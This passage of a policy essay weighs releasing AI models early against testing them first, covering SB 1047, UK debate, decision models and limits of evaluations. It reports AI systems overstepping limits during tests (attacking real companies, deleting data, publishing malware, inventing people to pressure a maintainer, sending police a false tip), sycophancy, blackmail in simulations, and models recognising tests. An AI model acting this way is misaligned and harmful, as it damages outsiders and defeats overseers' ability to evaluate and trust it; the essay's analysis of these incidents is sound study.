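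*ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but says this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. The essay still finds the policy conclusions plausible, for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is extraordinary, it would be dangerous for the West to slow down its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. People can therefore favour early release without thinking that AI is fairly safe.

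The argument is also narrower than some opponents of regulation would like. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, notes that the argument doesn't apply to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

### What people learn only from use

Some faults become apparent only once many people use a model. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, users who talked to it at length found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them. The harm was mostly embarrassment. Microsoft said very long conversations confused the model, and ten days after the launch the company limited users to five questions at a time.

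Narayanan and Kapoor give a more serious example. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" were ones doctors had already spotted.

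The sepsis tool is weaker evidence for releasing first than it seems, because the check that exposed its problem could have been done before hundreds of hospitals bought it. Independent researchers compared the tool's predictions with one hospital system's records. The case shows that a developer's own tests may miss what happens in real use, which is equally a reason to let outsiders test a product in realistic conditions before it is widely used.

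Correction after release also doesn't help the people already harmed. Adam Raine had already died when OpenAI acknowledged that long conversations could weaken ChatGPT's safeguards.

### Early laws and their mistakes

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate AI. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

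Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the classic example of the danger of writing a law too closely around current technology. Parliament was worried about heavy steam engines on roads, so it limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878, but the speed limits still applied to the first motor cars until it exempted light vehicles in 1896. An AI law that described today's chatbots too closely could go wrong in the same way when applied to something quite different.

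But a law can impose a duty without describing the technology, which answers Sunak's question. Negligence law required companies to take reasonable care long before software existed, and courts work out what that means for each new product. Sunak also didn't think ignorance justified doing nothing. In the same speech he said governments shouldn't rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", and he announced the institute that became AISI. His policy was to learn first and legislate later. AISI had been testing models for three years by late 2026, which raises the question of how much the government needs to know before it acts.

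### The duty of care that California vetoed

In 2024, California's legislature tried to write a flexible duty in SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on essential services. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

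The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" that a model was safe, but not to get a government licence. Legislators had softened this standard from "reasonable assurance" in an earlier draft. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors every year and be able to shut down any copies they controlled.

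Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom added that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on better evidence.

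These objections support different policies. Newsom's first reason, that small models may be equally dangerous, is an argument for a broader law. His second is an argument for regulating how models are used. That argument is strong for a model that sorts job applications, but regulating uses doesn't help much with the harms in SB 1047, because someone who releases a pathogen isn't running a licensed business that regulators can oversee.

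A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of where people use them. He had accepted the threshold he criticised, but for a much lighter duty. These positions can be consistent, since an inaccurate threshold does less damage if the companies it wrongly covers only have to publish a report. Still, his decision suggests that the strength of the duty mattered to him at least as much as how models were selected.

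### India's permission rule

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-tested" or unreliable. It also told them to label such models as potentially wrong, prevent bias and threats to the coming election, and report on their compliance within 15 days. The ministry acted shortly after Google's chatbot Gemini angered officials with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

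The advisory didn't define "under-tested" or specify which tests a model had to pass, who would judge the results or how long a decision would take. Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious company could have concluded that it needed permission for every model. Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require permission. Entrepreneurs protested, and within three days a minister said the rule applied only to large platforms, not start-ups.

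On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and kept the labels. The episode is good evidence that governments can write bad rules in a hurry, especially when reacting to a politically embarrassing answer. It is weaker evidence that early rules preserve early mistakes, because this mistake lasted two weeks. An advisory is much easier to withdraw than a statute, which is one reason to begin with guidance or to give a law an expiry date.

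### Britain's fear of losing access

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared such tests with the checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted them to cover open-weight models too. Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026) reports that she told the Doha Forum, an annual diplomatic conference, that "released models cannot be recalled". Lin's *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (2026) describes her request as addressed to developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai".

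Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty of this kind on the BBC the next day. He called compulsory independent checks before release "counter-productive" (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). His main worry was that passing a law might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, 2026). American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these models, and British organisations increasingly rent them through software subscriptions and cloud services. Reynolds said that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He also thought Britain might need the strongest models to defend itself against the dangers they create.

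Metreweli and Reynolds may disagree less than they appear to. Reynolds objected to a law, and reports differ on whether Metreweli wanted tests to become a requirement or only the norm. But Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, directly disagrees with Reynolds. He says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, even if it can't control what American companies build. Three weeks earlier, his committee had called for evidence before release.

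Reynolds's fear has some basis. Google launched its chatbot Bard in Britain in March 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until July because of privacy questions. In 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release some new models in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain has fewer than 70 million, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain out.

In most such cases, though, Europeans only had to wait for the product. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check, and the service returned within about a month. A brief delay does some harm, but much less than losing access permanently. OpenAI has also asked the US Congress to require evaluation before deployment, so leaving Britain over a similar requirement would be awkward, unless the British version was much slower or conflicted with the American one.

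The more plausible danger is that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Officials fear this, according to The Guardian's account, which Constantin cites. Developers might well share less with testers who could use the results against them. But if Britain can't legislate for fear of losing access that companies grant voluntarily, AISI's position is weak and those companies have considerable influence over British law.

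Reynolds would prefer an agreement through the G20. His colleague Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, made a similar case in October, saying that no single country could address these problems, but he also promised to "legislate wherever necessary". International rules would remove the fear that companies would avoid Britain. However, Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, cites reports that the White House has urged the G20 to stay "hands off" on new international rules. If the United States won't agree, waiting for the G20 could mean there is no duty.

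American opponents of regulation worry more about falling behind than about losing access. President Trump says that slowing American laboratories would give China an advantage. This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against a short test. A two-week check would only slightly reduce a lead measured in months, while a review with no time limit could eliminate it. Britain has less of a lead to lose because it has hardly any frontier developers.

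### When uncertainty justifies waiting

Supporters of early release often describe their opponents as followers of the precautionary principle, which has a mild version and a strong one. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed to a mild version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't require a ban or put the burden of proof on anyone. The strong version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

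The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because it forbids every option. Withholding an AI model is also risky, because the model might have found a dangerous flaw in a hospital's software or helped someone develop a treatment. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer by trying things and correcting their errors, so a rule against any trial without a guarantee of safety would also stop them from learning.

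Sunstein still favoured precautions against the worst catastrophes, and Wildavsky's argument applies only to errors that people survive and can learn from. Whether to release first therefore depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be, what people would lose by waiting and what they would learn from the delay.

Suppose a model yields benefits worth 10 a year for two years but has a 5 percent chance of being harmful. The developer can find out whether it is harmful by waiting a year. If the developer releases it now and it proves harmful, they can withdraw it after a year, but by then it will have caused a loss of 100.

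release now = 95% × 20 + 5% × (10 − 100) = 14.5

wait a year = 95% × 10 = 9.5

Releasing now is better, even though it will sometimes cause harm that waiting would have avoided. Now suppose nobody can withdraw the model, and a harmful one causes a loss of 400 over the two years.

release now = 95% × 20 + 5% × (20 − 400) = 0

wait a year = 9.5

Waiting is now much better, although the model is no more likely to be harmful than before. The ability to withdraw the model matters because it limits the loss. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds about 200 if the developer can withdraw the model, or 210 if it can't.

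The decision also depends on how likely harm is. With a loss of 400 and no way to withdraw the model, someone who thinks the chance of harm is 1 percent should release it, because releasing is worth 16 and waiting is worth 9.9. The two choices are equal at about 2.6 percent, so two reasonable people who agree on everything else could still disagree about release if one thinks the chance is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 5 percent.

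### What if only use reveals the danger?

So far, waiting has been valuable because the government learns whether the model is harmful. If it can learn this only when people use the model, a cautious government gives up a year of benefits without learning anything. To compare the cases, suppose the loss of 400 consists of 200 for each year people use the model.

| How people learn of the danger | If the model is harmful | Release now | Wait a year |
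|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Withdraw it after a loss of 100 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| By waiting | No withdrawal, loss of 400 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Only through use | Withdraw it after a loss of 100 | 14.5 | 5 |
| Only through use | No withdrawal, loss of 400 | 0 | 0 |

The case for releasing a model is stronger when only use reveals the danger and the developer can withdraw the model. If nobody can withdraw it, waiting loses its advantage, but releasing it is no more attractive than before, and never releasing it is also worth 0.

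Two economic models explore this disagreement. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from them even if the chatbots are found to harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's power.

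In their model people learn simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many or few sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should switch when:

extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back and suffer damage of one to five times their output. The chance of a disaster therefore starts at 1 percent a year. After 20 years without one, the probability that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8 percent. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up later. Every sector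 has switched after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do grows with its power, because faster improvement then also means a worse disaster. If the benefits will grow enormously in any case, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the damage would be less than the benefits, a better technology should spread faster.

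The 40 to 60 years is an illustration, not a forecast or a recommended timetable. It assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which improves by 2 percent a year, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. A technology that was already much more useful would justify earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

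Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people can discover a technology's dangers without using it, which he calls "lab learning". In his model, people choose how widely to use AI in each of two periods, and they can discover harm only through use. If half of the possible users adopt a harmful system, there is a 50 percent chance that anyone notices the harm by the second period.

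If people can stop using AI when it proves harmful, Gans finds that they should adopt it either fully or not at all. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, full adoption is worthwhile if:

*b* − *μd* + (1 − *μ*)*b* > 0

Here *b* is the benefit in each period, *d* is the damage in each period from harmful AI, and *μ* is the chance that the AI is harmful. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit of continuing if the system proves safe. With a benefit of 10, damage of 100 and a 5 percent chance of harm, the sum is 14.5, as in the table.

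What developers learn from a release can justify it even when the first period has an expected loss. At a 15 percent chance of harm, that loss is 5, but the chance to continue with a safe system is worth 8.5. Release is worthwhile up to about an 18 percent chance of harm, compared with 10 percent if only the first period is counted.

Gans's model again gives a reason for caution when adoption is irreversible. Optimists should still adopt fully and pessimists not at all, but people in between should begin with part of the market. In the last row of the table, releasing to half of the users is worth about 2.4, while releasing to everyone or to nobody is worth 0.

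The value of a partial release depends heavily on how likely it is to expose a harmful model. If a release to one-tenth of users were certain to do so, it would be worth about 8.6, nearly as much as learning the truth by waiting. Gans assumes that so small a release would miss the danger nine times out of ten, which makes it worth only 0.9. OpenAI tried a similar approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model it feared people would use for fake news and spam. It released increasingly large versions over nine months, and published the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This method is well suited to detecting common abuses such as spam, but a small trial is unlikely to include a rare user, such as a terrorist, who would do serious harm.

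Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to those of earlier information technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution applies best where harm is severe and lasting. The models therefore support treating different dangers differently more than they support either side. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a form of regulation by use, in which low-risk sectors may adopt the technology freely while high-risk ones wait until people have more confidence in it. But neither model accounts for criminals who ignore limits on use.

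### The power to correct

In the examples where releasing first is best, someone notices the harm after a year and withdraws the model. If that took two years, the model would do damage for twice as long. Withdrawal after one year is realistic for a chatbot running on its developer's own computers, if the developer learns of the problem and is willing to act, but, as Metreweli pointed out, not for an open-weight model.

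Britain would have trouble correcting many problems after release. Byrne's committee says the country neither requires developers to report incidents nor has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office can enforce their own rules, but a fault in a model may affect sectors that neither covers. If a government rejects checks before release because it expects to correct problems later, it has a particularly strong reason to create the powers Britain lacks.

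Neither power would make a company ask permission to release a model. Reynolds could therefore support both and still object to compulsory tests, though he would have to decide whether these powers might also drive American companies away.

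## Can tests before release show that a model is safe?

The compulsory tests that Reynolds rejected would be useful only if they could show a government how a model will behave once people use it. A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but a model that fails the test may still be able to do it.

Breaking into a practice network shows that a model has the skill to do so. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. Someone else may later get the same model to succeed.

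Developers mostly look for three things before release:

- **Dangerous capabilities.** Testers find out what the model can do, for example by asking it to attack a simulated network or explain the difficult steps in growing a pathogen.
- **Resistance to misuse.** Experts play the part of criminals and try to get past the model's refusals and filters.
- **Behaviour when acting alone.** Testers give the model a task that it could finish more easily by cheating, lying or breaking a rule, and watch what it does.

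Behaviour is the hardest of these to test, because testers have to find out what a model will do as well as what it can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such evaluations as "still nascent". Anthropic first included a detailed assessment of this kind in May 2025, according to its *System Card* (2025) for two Claude models.

### Faults that nobody tested for

Nobody can list everything people will ask of a general-purpose model, so tests cover only a small part of its uses. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because of a fault the company had not found in testing.

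The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch:

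| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly off |

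None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the unease of a few testers.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

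The episode supports releasing first and correcting later, because within three days ordinary use exposed a fault that the tests had missed. But OpenAI could withdraw the update only because the model ran on its own computers. It also had a warning before launch and could have acted on it without exposing the public to the fault. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the test scores look good.

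OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but this may not have fully fixed the problem. Adam Raine's parents blame GPT-4o for his death earlier that month. If they are right, versions of the model with a related fault had been passing OpenAI's tests for nearly a year.

Developers usually add a test for each fault they discover, but these tests don't help much in finding the next fault. The Jerusalem Post reported that in simulated office scenarios in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of cases. After Anthropic worked on the problem, a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got a perfect score on those tests. In July 2026 Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder, which a test for blackmail could hardly have predicted.

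### Harm during tests

Models can also do harm while developers are testing them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems too. In September it analysed four such incidents, all from hacking exercises that it regularly runs before releasing a model. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left them connected.

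In an exercise with a fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran that episode, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck.

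The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that contained mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and could not be solved without going beyond the permitted targets.

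AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case from July. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them over a total of 122 runs. It had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within about an hour.

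In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

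AISI accepted some of the blame. It hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also pointed out that the public can't get these models in the form it tested, but Anthropic already offered Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that these partners get it without the safety filters built into Fable 5, the related public model.

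AISI said it would now require a reason for giving a model internet access and would monitor runs as they happen. It also searched about 40,000 older records for similar behaviour. Anthropic, which had four incidents of its own, tightened its monitoring and gave METR wide access to investigate them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were also pausing some training and slowing some releases, or offering models to selected partners first.

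On 9 October Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached restricted data, evaded limits on one of its tools and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

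Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip through a web form. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, and the model wrote that it might have seen someone nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and the police never investigated it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

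Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since many customers will connect their agents to the internet.

### Does European law cover the tests?

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing because it exempts research.

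The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The models did reach real companies. However, the AI Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic thought its exercises were offline. The developers could reasonably argue that reaching those companies by accident doesn't count as such a trial.

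The Commission can reasonably reply that the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover tests of a model already on the market, such as Haiku 4.5, though a false tip falls well short of the large-scale harm the duty is meant to address.

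If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate a finished model but not the stage when the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. Companies would still have to obey other laws, including those against hacking.

### Models that recognise a test

A less realistic test is also easier for a model to recognise. AISI told Burnham that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests in 85 percent of runs, which could make a pass almost no evidence of safety. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches dangerous models 90 percent of the time and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. But if a dangerous model recognises the test 85 percent of the time and then behaves well, the test catches it only 13.5 percent of the time, and a model that passes still has about an 18 percent chance of being dangerous.

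Models don't necessarily behave better when they think they are in a test, though. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation and attacked it anyway. Anthropic took those statements at face value in July, but by September it thought the model had been reasoning towards a convenient conclusion. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies were much more likely to judge the system real. Stronger hints that the target was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

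Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found something similar when they recreated AISI's test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation can do as much damage as one that doesn't.

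Good behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they more often realise they are being tested.

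Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. When it added more exercises in good behaviour to a model's training, the model did less of this biased reasoning on a test not used in the training. But AISI (2026) found that the newer models more often said they were being tested. Both explanations may be partly true. Another simulated test won't easily show how much each contributes, because the models may recognise that test too.

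### Right once and right every time

Even a model that does not recognise a test can pass it one day and fail it the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions were arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered every question in a group correctly four times in a row for only 86 percent of the groups.

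If errors were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The models did better because they tended to fail on the same questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. Testers can expose the consistent failures by asking more questions, but they will find the intermittent ones only by repeating the same question.

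The Google researchers kept only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, so the 86 percent is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in ordinary work. People answered about 91 percent of the original questions correctly. But the study does show that single tries can hide large differences in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when a model had to be right every time.

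Rare misbehaviour is also easy to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. If AISI had run the model only five times, it would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

Criminals, like testers, benefit from repeated attempts. If a filter has an independent 99 percent chance of blocking each forbidden request, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may notice the attempts and ban the user, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model.

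### Dangers that tests did find

Tests have still found serious dangers in time for developers to act. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company decided not to release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

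Anthropic learned less from its tests about how the same model would behave. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" so far, but also thought it probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who may take clients to more dangerous places than a beginner would.

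Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day was too short to test how the model would behave over long tasks on a network.

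Tests of behaviour have had some success too. In January 2026, Anthropic tried its pre-release audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company, and found that the audits can catch an overt saboteur. A model that hid its intentions would be a harder test. Despite their faults, AISI's July runs revealed a kind of deception that AISI had never seen a model use against real people. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour behind its own incidents.

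AISI has also shown that such tests don't need the real internet. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in hacking exercises where other AI models simulated everything it interacted with. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result doesn't show that the public version would succeed.

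### What a passed test can support

Testers can draw the firmest conclusion when a model fails a test of dangerous skills by a wide margin. If it can't manage even the easy steps of an attack, despite good tools and plenty of attempts, a developer has a reasonable case that it won't help an expert much. That case could even support publishing the model's weights, provided the developer allows for improvements other people might make later. But fewer of the strongest models now fail such tests.

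Once a model has a dangerous skill, the developer has to rely on safeguards, such as filters, or on the model's good behaviour. If experts spend weeks trying to get past the filters and fail, that supports releasing the model only if it runs on the developer's own computers with those filters on. Good behaviour in a test supports an even narrower claim, because it may depend on the situation and on whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

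Even with perfectly realistic tests, it would take an enormous number of them to show that a serious failure is very rare. If a model gets through *n* independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that:

chance of failure per run < about 3 ÷ *n*

To show that an agent does serious damage in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 300,000 runs would take 342 years if run one after another. A developer can do many runs at once, but it also has to check them all for damage. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still do serious damage 10 times a day.

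Developers can make a better case that a model is safe by combining tests with other evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR independently reviewed their report. The report's conclusion covered the models in use in summer 2025, and Anthropic would have to make the case again for stronger ones.

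A regulator could use this kind of evidence to approve a limited release, with the filters on and someone monitoring for problems, then widen access as experience accumulates.

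## Can a check before release keep pace with software?

Widening access to a model step by step takes time, and developers replace their models every few months. Some opponents of checks before release argue that no review could keep up. They have three complaints:

- Developers release new versions so often that a long review might end after the model's successor is ready.
- A model can start behaving differently without becoming a new version. The developer may rewrite its standing instructions, a customer may train it further, or someone may connect it to a payment account. Officials would then have approved something that people no longer use.
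- If every change needs permission, so do repairs. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day its flattery became clear, and a week's wait for approval would have left hundreds of millions of people using the faulty version.

### What share of a model's life a review would take

Anthropic's release dates suggest how serious the first complaint is. The table shows how long four of its models were the newest in their line, and what share of that time reviews of different lengths would have taken. Anthropic says it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research. The American executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a model, and an earlier draft allowed 90.

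| Model | Newest in its line | Days | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May to 5 August 2025 | 75 | 19% | 40% | 120% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August to 24 November 2025 | 111 | 13% | 27% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 to 5 February 2026 | 73 | 19% | 41% | 123% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June to 1 September 2026 | 84 | 17% | 36% | 107% |

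The start date for Fable 5 comes from Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*, which reports that the model disappeared three days after launch. The end date, when Fable 5.1 replaced it, comes from mythos.one's online guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

A 90-day review would have outlasted three of the four models, so the objection is very strong against a long review of every version but much weaker against a two-week one.

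The percentages also overstate the delay, because they are calculated as if the next model would still arrive on its original date. If Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each waited 30 days, Fable 5 would still be the newest version for 84 days. The public would always be a month behind, but the delay wouldn't grow, because the developer could build the next model while officials tested the current one. It would grow only if developers had to stop work during each review, or couldn't use the new model to help build its successor. A constant one-month delay still matters to a hospital trying to fix its software before criminals attack it, and to a company whose foreign competitors don't have to wait.

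Staffing may be a bigger problem than delay. If developers release models at a steady rate, the average number of reviews going on at once is:

number of developers × length of review ÷ time between releases

If five developers each release a model every 84 days, a 90-day review puts an average of between five and six models under review at a time. A 30-day review puts about two under review, and a 14-day review fewer than one. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) doubt whether the government's testing office could review every model waiting in a 90-day window. They cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months.

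### Reviewing only the large changes

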